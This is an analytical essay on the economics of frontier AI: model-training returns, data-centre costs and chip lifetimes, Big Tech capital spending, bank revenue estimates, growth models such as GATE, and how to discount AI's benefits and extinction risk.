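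### How long a model earns

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). If the $5 billion model earned for only six months, it would need a gross profit of about $5.4 billion to break even. A company with Anthropic's sales could earn that, but it would be very hard for a small one.

The 80% figure probably understates how long models last, because revenue is growing so fast. Suppose a model brings in 80% of the company's revenue in its first six months and 20% in the next six, and total revenue doubles between the two periods. The model earns a third of its lifetime revenue in the second period, rather than the fifth that the percentages suggest.

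It also matters whether a company's own new model or a rival's displaces the older one. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, so most of the money that left its older models probably went to its newer ones. When a company replaces its own model, the new model's NPV should count only the profit it adds. If the older model would have earned $2 billion during the new model's first year, the new model adds $2 billion that year instead of $4 billion, and its NPV falls from zero to −$1.7 billion. But if rivals would have taken those customers without the new model, the full $4 billion counts. The same model can therefore be a bad investment for a company without close competitors and a reasonable one for a company that has them.

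### Imitation by cheaper models

Imitators are the main threat to the second year of profit. If software progress is tenfold a year, as Ho estimated, a rival could match the $5 billion model a year later for about $500 million, even without cheaper chips. It might pay much less if it can train on the original model's answers. Open-weight models follow after about four months on average and sell for little more than they cost to run.

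In the example, a 50% chance that imitators wipe out the second year's profit lowers the NPV by about $0.8 billion. To make up for it, the developer would have to earn almost $0.9 billion more in the first year. This is a reason to charge high prices early, but high prices also encourage customers to try the imitators sooner.

Anthropic was still growing despite imitation, but its growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this mainly to competition, since users disliked several of Anthropic's models that year and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) suggests that demand for products such as Claude Code may instead be close to saturation. If competition is the main cause, a better model should win customers back, so the return on further training is high, whereas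 if demand is close to saturation, even a much better model would add little revenue. Sales after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November should help show which explanation is better.

### What each model adds to the next

A model that loses money by itself may still be worth training for what its developer learns. In the version of the example where the model earns for only one year, its NPV is −$1.5 billion. If the experiments behind it cut the cost of the next model, trained a year later, by 20% from $10 billion, the company saves $2 billion. That saving is worth $1.7 billion today, which makes the combined NPV slightly positive.

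The company also keeps its position in the market. Customers who have built their systems around one company's models are likely to try its next one first, and their payments help fund the research. Staying near the frontier is worth more when AI systems speed up research. Mowshowitz interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The feedback loop can matter even if it isn't strong enough to sustain itself, because a model that makes the next year's research 10% more productive is worth a lot to a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on it.

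These benefits are real but easy to exaggerate. Rivals learn from published research, from the model's answers and from the staff they hire, so part of any lead soon disappears. And if the company justifies each model's loss by the value of the next model, some future model has to earn enough to cover all the losses.

Investors in Anthropic are largely betting on those future models. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate, and gross margins of 40% to 50%. If the margin fell below 35%, the company's fair value would drop by 70% to 81%.

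## The present value of data centres and chips

AI developers rent much of their computing power from companies that own data centres. These companies pay for land, buildings, power connections and chips before earning anything, and have to recover the money before the chips become obsolete. Analysts' estimates of how long chips take to become obsolete differ so much that the same site can appear to be a clear success or a large loss, depending on which estimate is used.

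### The capital charge

Suppose an owner invests one dollar, wants a return of r a year, and expects the asset to earn the same amount R each year for n years. The investment breaks even when the discounted earnings add up to the dollar:

R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … + R/(1 + r)ⁿ = 1

Summing the series and solving for R gives the capital charge:

R = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

At 10% over five years, R is 26.4 cents, so a site that costs $40 billion must earn about $10.6 billion a year after power and other running costs. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that a site costs about $42 billion per gigawatt of capacity to build and about $0.84 billion per gigawatt a year to run. The $40 billion site would therefore have a capacity of roughly one gigawatt.

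| Useful life | Capital charge | Revenue needed, with running costs | Revenue needed if the building lasts 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $16.1 billion | $16.9 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 5 years | $10.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 8 years | $7.5 billion | $8.3 billion | $7.7 billion |

In the last column, only the servers, chips and networking wear out on the schedule in the first column. Goldman assumes these make up 70% of the cost and that the land and buildings, known as the shell, make up the rest.

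If the owner signs up customers for exactly $11.4 billion a year, the site breaks even over five years. At that revenue, its NPV is −$13.8 billion if the whole site becomes worthless after three years and +$16.3 billion if it keeps earning for eight.

Rents also tend to fall as better chips arrive. If earnings after running costs drop by 20% a year, the site needs to earn $15.1 billion in its first year to break even over five years, and by the fifth year it earns $6.2 billion. A chip that works for all five years can therefore still be a bad investment, even if its first-year rent looks high.

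### How long do chips earn?

Company accounts are the weakest evidence, because managers choose the useful life. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over six years. For the $28 billion of equipment in the example, that comes to $4.7 billion a year. A three-year life would raise the yearly cost to $9.3 billion and lower reported profit by the difference, without changing the cash the site brings in. Some sceptics argue for three years because Nvidia now releases new chips every year.

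Rents show what customers will pay for old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* looked at Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, and the spot rent rose by 20%. On one open-weight model, the A100 produced text more cheaply than its successor, the H100.

Ornn also estimates that a customer who commits to an A100 for five years pays 80% of the one-month price per month, although the chip will be over eleven years old when the contract ends. For the B200, a much newer chip, the customer pays 54%. Because a five-year price is an average, Ornn's estimates imply that B200 rents in the fourth and fifth years will be 31% of today's one-month price. The equivalent figure for the H100 is 47%, close to what a 20% yearly decline would produce.

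This is good evidence that chips can earn money for more than three years, but not that they will keep earning as much as they do today. Ornn sells price data, and its long-term prices are analysts' estimates that nobody is obliged to trade at. Old chips have also benefited from a shortage. Goldman expects companies to install about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028, so a chip bought next year will face far more competition as it ages than the A100 did. An owner short of power may also scrap a working chip and replace it with one that does more with the same electricity.

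Resale prices would be a useful check, because a used chip should sell for roughly the present value of its remaining rents. After three years, the $40 billion site would still be worth 46% of its cost if earnings stayed constant, but only about 30% if they fell by 20% a year.

### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's comparison of their forecasts shows that their planned spending grew during the year.

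| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

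Other totals for 2026 are higher, partly because they cover more. The consulting firm Bain adds Oracle and gets $780 billion. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a figure near $800 billion that includes finance leases and customer prepayments. The investment bank Morgan Stanley forecasts that the same four companies will spend $917 billion on data centres in 2026 and $1.47 trillion in 2027. Its forecast is so far above the companies' own plans that it probably also includes leased capacity.

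The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, even though its cloud revenue doubled. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion.

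### Required revenue: from $300 billion to $6 trillion a year

The largest of the well-known estimates comes from Bain. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, argues that AI will have to create new sources of growth to justify the investment, because higher productivity won't be enough. According to Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capital spending is about 25% of revenue, as it tends to be at cloud providers. Dividing the spending by that share gives $6 trillion in annual revenue.

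Bain's calculation doesn't include a rate of return or a useful life. If the industry spent $1.5 trillion every year on sites like the one in the example, five years' worth of sites would be running at once, and they would need about $2.1 trillion a year to earn 10%. The other $3.9 trillion in Bain's figure corresponds to the other things a cloud company's revenue covers, such as software, staff, research and profit. The figure is therefore better read as how large the AI industry would be if its finances resembled cloud computing's.

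The result is also proportional to the spending forecast. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) assumed spending would reach $500 billion a year by 2030. Forecast spending and required revenue have both tripled since then.

Bain expects existing products to bring in at most $1.8 trillion by 2031. It estimates that self-driving vehicles, robots, industrial simulation and chatbot advertising could add about $1.5 trillion. Products that don't exist yet would have to supply the remaining $2.7 trillion. Bain sells advice to companies looking for new revenue, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

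Goldman's $1.42 trillion is a total for the three years from 2028 to 2030, or about $475 billion a year. It covers only what six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027, which Goldman puts at $1.73 trillion. The fullest public account of the method is by Zhang, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Zhao, in *高盛测算*, on the same site, gives the intermediate steps, from which the yearly sum can be rebuilt:

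| Yearly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Depreciation (equipment over 5 years, shells over 15) | $276 billion |
| Profit before tax for a 15% return | $164 billion |
| Power and operations, about 41 gigawatts | $34 billion |
| Revenue needed | about $475 billion |

Goldman applies the 15% return to average yearly spending of $863 billion, which is half of the total, so it is less demanding than it sounds. After-tax profit is then about $130 billion a year, or 7.5% of all the money spent. This is defensible because the book value of the equipment falls as it ages and averages roughly half its cost. But a 15% annual return on the full $1.73 trillion corresponds to Goldman's 30% case, which requires $1.89 trillion over the three years.

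Chip life matters about as much. Replacing Goldman's five years with three, with everything else unchanged, raises the three-year total from $1.42 trillion to $1.91 trillion. With eight years, the total falls to about $1.15 trillion.

Another Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, estimated that the largest American AI infrastructure companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to Jiemian's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). This is compatible with Goldman's $1.42 trillion figure, because in the calculation behind that figure, a return of zero requires about $0.9 trillion over three years, or about $300 billion a year.

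Morgan Stanley instead estimated the return a gigawatt of data-centre capacity earns at a given price. Li's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* reports the results for three kinds of business.

| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | $23 billion | 31% |
| Selling a model's output, on the company's own chips | $30 billion | 46% |
| Selling a model's output, on rented chips | $41 billion | 25% |

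Goldman's target works out at $11.6 billion of revenue per gigawatt, about half of Morgan Stanley's lowest figure. The two banks' calculations are nevertheless consistent. Morgan Stanley's 46% return is based on an after-tax profit of $17.9 billion per gigawatt, which implies an investment of about $39 billion. If a rental site requires the same investment and is taxed at 21%, cutting its revenue from $23 billion to $11.6 billion lowers the return from 31% to about 8%, close to Goldman's 7.5% on all the money spent.

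Morgan Stanley and Goldman therefore disagree mainly about future prices. The returns Morgan Stanley estimates depend on rents staying close to their current level, while Goldman assumes long-run prices well below current ones, according to the Chinese news service Zhitong Finance.

Both banks earn fees when technology companies raise money, and Goldman rates all six companies' shares as a "buy". Goldman's figure for required revenue also leaves out leases and other commitments that don't appear on the companies' balance sheets. Zhao puts such commitments at about $3 trillion across the AI industry.

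### One more site

High returns on existing data centres don't guarantee a good return on the next one. Suppose ten identical sites each earn $20 billion a year, and someone builds an eleventh. If a 1% fall in rents raises demand by 2%, rents have to fall by about 5% to fill the new site. Each site then earns $19.1 billion, and the total rises from $200 billion to about $210 billion.

A newcomer would earn $19.1 billion from the new site, well above the $11.4 billion it needs. But a company that already owned the other ten would gain only about $10 billion, so it would lose money by building. When many companies each own a small share, each has reason to keep building after the industry as a whole has stopped gaining. The largest owners have more to lose from falling rents, though a company that holds back may lose customers to its rivals.

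Contract prices suggest that customers expect rents to fall. In October, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build and assumed it would bring in $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $40 billion matches the price of only the shortest contracts, which last three to six months. Recent three-year contracts at one provider pay just over $20 billion a year, and five-year contracts pay between $9.7 billion and $18.7 billion. At 10% over five years, a $50 billion site needs about $14 billion a year, so some of these five-year contracts would not cover it.

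By early December, spot rents had not yet started to fall. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Ornn's price for a B200 had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, while the research firm SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. At such rents, a cloud provider recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Amazon estimates that recovering the cost of servers and networking takes about three years.

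Other evidence points to a growing surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. The sources may disagree partly because they measure different things. In October, for example, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Trends within a single index are therefore more reliable than comparisons between indexes.

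Token prices add to the uncertainty. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that they have fallen this year while chip rents have risen. Better software can explain part of this, since a chip that produces more tokens per hour can earn more even as each token gets cheaper. But if token prices fall faster than output per chip rises, developers will eventually be unable to pay current rents.

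### The value of waiting

An owner who is unsure about future rents can wait. Suppose the $40 billion site will earn either $15 billion or $6 billion a year after running costs, for five years, with equal probability. Building now has an NPV of about −$0.2 billion. If the owner can wait a year, learn which amount the site will earn, and build only if it is the higher one, the NPV is $7.7 billion. This assumes the higher rents will still be available a year later. In a shortage, they may be gone by then, and rivals may have taken the land and power.

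As a compromise, the owner in the example could build only the shell now, for $12 billion, and decide a year later whether to buy $28 billion of chips. The NPV of this plan is +$1.1 billion, even if an empty shell is worth nothing. In practice an empty shell is worth something, because its owner can fill it with other hardware or use it for ordinary cloud computing. Amazon says its shells last more than 30 years, long enough for five or six generations of servers.

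Alphabet's long-term commitments secure scarce equipment and energy, but they limit how far it can cut its spending if rents fall. At the end of September, it had promised to make $924 billion of future purchases and had a further $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

### Customers who depend on investors

Goldman's main evidence that the revenue will arrive is a backlog of signed contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion in contracts by mid-2026, and by Goldman's method the three companies need only $1.0 trillion between 2028 and 2030. But Zhao notes that the backlog includes some non-cloud business, and that a considerable part comes from a few AI laboratories that rely on investors to pay their bills. If a laboratory's spending grows faster than its profits, it needs continued outside funding to honour a five-year contract.

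Suppose a laboratory agrees to pay $13 billion a year for the $40 billion site. If it always pays, the site's NPV over five years is $6.1 billion. If the laboratory instead has a 10% chance of failing each year, and the owner could then get only $6 billion a year from someone else, the NPV falls to about −$0.5 billion. The low replacement rent is realistic because laboratories are most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and several might return their chips at the same time.

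Short contracts make it even easier for customers to leave. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google let them cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. In November, Parekh reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%. Some smaller developers have also committed to renting more servers than they need and are quietly trying to sublet the surplus, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

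Guarantees can move this risk to another company but don't remove it. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion of guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to CFi.CN. The guarantees make it easier for those customers to buy Nvidia's chips today, but if demand falls, Nvidia would have to pay out on them just as its own sales were shrinking.

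## The value to society, and how to discount it

A developer or a data-centre owner counts only the money it receives. Users, rivals, imitators and bystanders also gain or lose when a company trains a model, and a government that wants to subsidise, tax or restrain AI has to count all these gains and losses.

### Who else gains and loses

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model whose gross profits have a present value of $6 billion. The developer gains $1 billion, but society's gain depends on several other amounts.

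| Present value | Developer's accounts | Society's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | −$5 billion | −$5 billion |
| Gross profit | +$6 billion | +$6 billion |
| Profit lost by rivals | not counted | −$3 billion |
| Users' gain beyond what they pay | not counted | +$4 billion |
| Gains from imitation | not counted | +$2 billion |
| Harm to others | not counted | −$1 billion |
| NPV | +$1 billion | +$3 billion |

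Society gains three times as much as the developer here. If the harm were $5 billion instead, society would lose $1 billion, but the developer would still choose the project.

Imitation lowers the developer's return but raises society's. A cheap copy might wipe out a model's second year of profit, but it gives the copy's customers the same work for less. Profit taken from rivals only moves money between companies, so a company can earn a lot from a slightly better model that adds little to what society already had.

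In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub points out that companies in winner-take-all markets may invest too much, because each wants to claim the monopoly profits first. He also lists harms that developers don't pay for, including political instability and a loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. Economists usually expect companies to do too little research, since others can copy the results, but Golub doubts that this is clearly true of AI.

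### What a planner would spend

Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, to study these questions by simulating the world economy. *GATE* (2025) models a planner who chooses all investment to give a typical household the best stream of consumption over time. The planner doesn't care which company earns a profit, so transfers between rivals don't count as gains.

Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. Buying chips quickly is expensive. If x is the year's purchases divided by the computing power that already exists, each unit costs

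((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

times the normal price, where a and χ describe how hard it is to speed up production. GATE uses values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, buying as much computing power as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and buying five times as much costs 14 times the normal price.

Chips and software together determine effective compute, which in GATE covers running models as well as training them. Better software gets more out of every chip at once, but hardware improvements come only with new purchases. About 30% of the chip stock breaks down or becomes obsolete each year.

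Training then determines which tasks AI can do. AI takes over no new tasks until its effective training compute passes a lower threshold, and it can do every task once it reaches an upper one. In between, each tenfold increase automates the same share of the tasks that people still did at the start. If the thresholds were 10^30 and 10^36 operations, for example, 10^33 would automate half of them. Longer reasoning can also let a model do slightly more tasks. In one of the paper's examples, allowing 100 times the inference compute has the same effect as ten times the training compute.

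The rest of the compute runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. They combine with people, capital and land to produce the next year's output, and the planner reinvests part of it.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with GATE's default settings, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The five American companies that build most AI infrastructure spent $381 billion that year, about one sixty-fifth as much. Potlogea and Ho attribute the model's high figure to the potential value of automating work. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point a year sooner might be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

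### How far to trust the $25 trillion

Epoch AI doesn't treat the number as a forecast. It calls the immediate jump in investment unrealistic in its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), and warns in the documentation that the model's quantitative predictions are unreliable. Potlogea and Ho think the 23% growth in the world economy that the default run predicts for 2027 is extremely unlikely.

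The automation thresholds matter most. GATE assumes that enough compute will automate every task, including physical ones, without robots, and by default the planner knows exactly how much compute that takes. Few investors would put a quarter of world output into chips without that knowledge. Potlogea and Ho tested a version with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, and in which developers capture only part of the value of their research. Investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still about $16 trillion. Limiting what developers capture made almost no difference by itself, probably because most of the money goes to chips and factories rather than research.

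This test is less demanding than it sounds, since it still gives full automation a 50% chance. It also keeps GATE's treatment of adjustment costs, which raise the price of rapid expansion without delaying it. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, as the GATE paper notes, so nobody could have turned $25 trillion into working chips in 2025 at any price.

Bottlenecks between tasks affect the result less than economists might expect. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, but Potlogea and Ho report that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in growth. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. When they combined the two earlier changes with an assumption that displaced workers never find other work, growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation.

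The outside reviewers disagree about the direction of the remaining errors. Golub objects that GATE assumes the relationship between people and machines never changes. An AI system that makes an experienced lawyer more valuable today might replace her later, and people may also find new tasks that the model leaves out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whose comments Epoch AI also published, thinks the model is far too conservative because it effectively ignores AI systems that work faster or better than any human. Even its most aggressive scenarios are slower than he expects.

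Potlogea and Ho find it reassuring that criticism comes from both sides, but errors in opposite directions may not be similar in size, so this shouldn't reassure them much. They are more convincing when they admit that investors may see flaws in the model that its builders have missed.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how productive AI must become to justify the five companies' planned spending, assuming that the last dollar just breaks even. They find that the AI sector's productivity would need to rise 2.7-fold, which would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Two further rises of the same size would bring the total to 58 points. The 5-point figure is far below GATE's default path, but companies invest according to what they expect to earn, so their spending is weak evidence about gains that go to users.

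The $25 trillion figure is most useful as a measure of the stakes. If full automation were certain and computing power were the only obstacle, full automation would be worth far more than anyone now spends on it. GATE can't establish whether either condition is true.

### From output back to investment

GATE contains a loop in which AI raises output and output pays for more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong such loops must be for growth to keep accelerating. It combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which AI improves the chips and software it runs on. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

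In an economy without AI, workers might earn 60% of income and the owners of capital 40%. If output rises by 1% and people save a constant share of it, capital eventually rises by 1% too, which adds another 0.4% to output. The loop therefore has a strength of 0.4, and because this is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

If AI does 13% of the workers' tasks, capital, including chips, earns 0.4 + 0.13 × 0.6, or 48%, of income, and the strength of the loop rises to 0.48. Without research, an explosion needs a strength of one. But the extra output also pays for AI researchers, who find better algorithms and chips, so the next dollar of investment buys more work. If these research effects add another 0.52, the total reaches one.

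In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating 13% of tasks is the threshold for explosive growth, if AI automates every sector equally and research yields what it has in the past. Automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished less steeply than those of other research. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

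Cunningham and colleagues judged the research loop too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. But the strengths of separate loops add, so the research loop and an economic loop could together exceed one, the threshold for sustained acceleration, even if each is below it.

However, the 13% threshold is probably too low. It comes from a version of the model with an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. With a lower elasticity, AI's contribution shrinks as its work becomes abundant, and growth keeps accelerating only if machines take over new tasks quickly enough to compensate. The threshold counts tasks that AI does in place of people, whereas Acemoglu's estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade counts tasks on which it saves about a quarter of the labour cost, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

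Davidson and colleagues calculate that output may take many decades to take off if the loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold. In another of their simulations, AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. That simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and the infinite output mainly shows that its equations no longer describe a real economy.

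### The discount rate in a fast-growing world

Large future gains also have to be converted into today's money. For society as a whole, economists usually start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the discount rate, ρ is pure impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if θ = 1, a quarter as much if θ = 2, and an eighth as much if θ = 3.

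With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 5%, and growth of 10% gives 21%. A benefit of $1 trillion ten years from now is worth about $614 billion today at 5% and about $149 billion at 21%. The more AI raises growth, therefore, the less each future dollar is worth today.

But if AI makes the economy grow faster, its benefits may grow too. The last two columns of the table assume a benefit that arrives in ten years. It would be worth $1 trillion in today's economy, and it grows in proportion to output until it arrives.

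| θ | Discount rate at 2% growth | Discount rate at 10% growth | Fixed $1 trillion, 2% growth | Fixed $1 trillion, 10% growth | Growing benefit, 2% growth | Growing benefit, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 11% | $744 billion | $352 billion | $907 billion | $914 billion |
| 2 | 5% | 21% | $614 billion | $149 billion | $748 billion | $386 billion |
| 3 | 7% | 31% | $508 billion | $67 billion | $620 billion | $174 billion |

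At θ = 1 the two effects of growth cancel, so the benefit is worth about the same whether the economy grows quickly or slowly. At higher values of θ, faster growth reduces the present value of even a constant share of output. An analyst who discounts AI's gains at the usual 5% while forecasting 10% growth is inconsistent, and the resulting estimate of their value can be off by a factor of four.

The formula ignores risk. Wachter and Wachter allow for it by treating further AI booms as possible but uncertain. With a risk aversion of 3, the rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty makes people want to save. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points, since shares pay best when people are already rich. If both changes applied to the $40 billion data centre in the earlier example, its required return would rise from 10%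 to 13.5%, and it would have to earn $11.5 billion a year over five years instead of $10.6 billion.

Companies also use high discount rates to account for the risk of losing customers to rivals. The social discount rate should exclude that risk, because customers who switch still get the work.

### What interest rates reveal

The Ramsey formula implies that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if investors expected AI to bring rapid growth, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, add that a risk of extinction would have the same effect, since people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and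 concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

This is good evidence that investors don't regard an explosion as certain, but weak evidence about smaller probabilities. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, a 30-year bond should yield 5% if everyone expects 2% growth, and 21% if everyone expects 10%. But if investors see a 10% chance of the faster growth, the yield is only 5.4%, and even at a 50% chance it is 7.4%. The yield rises so little because a bond payment is worth much less in the fast-growth future, when people are richer, so the slow-growth future determines almost all of the price.

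Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another difficulty: economic growth can take different forms. If growth came mainly as new medical treatments that people would pay almost anything for, they might want to save more for the future even though they expected to be richer then.

Bond prices have also moved in the opposite direction to the simple theory's prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

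In the simplest model, with θ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Neither is what one would expect from good news about AI, and Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations. The gains might go mostly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of them and bid up the price of safe bonds. Or AI might make government debt safer, as Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if AI raised American growth by 2 points a year, government debt in 30 years would be about 65% of GDP instead of 120%. They estimate that the lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of any rise in interest rates.

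The pattern also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight releases and found that yields moved the other way after them, so the overall effect of AI releases may be smaller. Thirty dates is also a small sample when so much else affects bond yields. The investment firm PIMCO (2026) reports that ten-year yields rose by 0.51 percentage points between late February and late May 2026, and attributes most of the rise to changed expectations about the Federal Reserve. That rise is several times the typical movement around a model release.

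Andrews and Farboodi's findings suggest that investors take AI seriously enough for it to affect assets unrelated to technology. But nobody can yet translate the yields into an expected growth rate to use as g in the Ramsey formula.

### The chance of catastrophe

A risk of extinction enters the discount rate as an extra term. If p is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters to anyone, then

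r = ρ + θ × g + p

A yearly risk of 1% raises the discount rate from 5% to 6% and lowers the value of $1 trillion in ten years from $614 billion to $558 billion. In an earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi follow Charles Jones in allowing for both "doom" and "bliss", where bliss is a world so rich that nobody lacks anything. An extra dollar is worthless in either case, so the two have the same effect on bond prices.

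That adjustment suits a project that doesn't change the risk, such as a bridge, but it is badly misleading for one that creates the risk, because it counts only the money people would fail to collect and leaves out the loss of their lives.

Jones's work treats AI as a choice between growth and existential risk. To see the trade-off in a simple case, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that society can stop at any time and keep the consumption it has reached. Let V be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of V at risk, so it is worth continuing as long as

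0.10 > 0.01 × V

or V is below 10. Assume that V starts at 6. It then rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them while being alive means as much as ever. How fast it rises depends on θ. With c for consumption relative to today:

| θ | Value of a year of life, V | Consumption when V reaches 10 | Years of AI progress | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
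| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2.4% |

A society with θ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With θ = 2, it would stop after four and a half years. Every row uses the same technical forecasts about AI, so two people who agree on them could still disagree about whether to continue. But if the yearly risk were above about 1.7%, society shouldn't start, whatever the value of θ.

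The example leaves out some large considerations. If AI also cured diseases, part of the gain would be extra years of life, which don't lose value as people get richer, so society could reasonably accept more risk. Society should accept less risk if people also care about generations who would never be born.

The same reasoning can be used to price the risk from a single project. Suppose the world consumes $100 trillion a year and people value each year of life at six times their annual consumption. At a discount rate of 5% and growth of 2%, humanity's future is worth $600 trillion/0.03, or $20,000 trillion. A model that raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 therefore imposes an expected cost of $2 trillion, almost three times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. This cost does not appear in the accounts of the company that trains the model.
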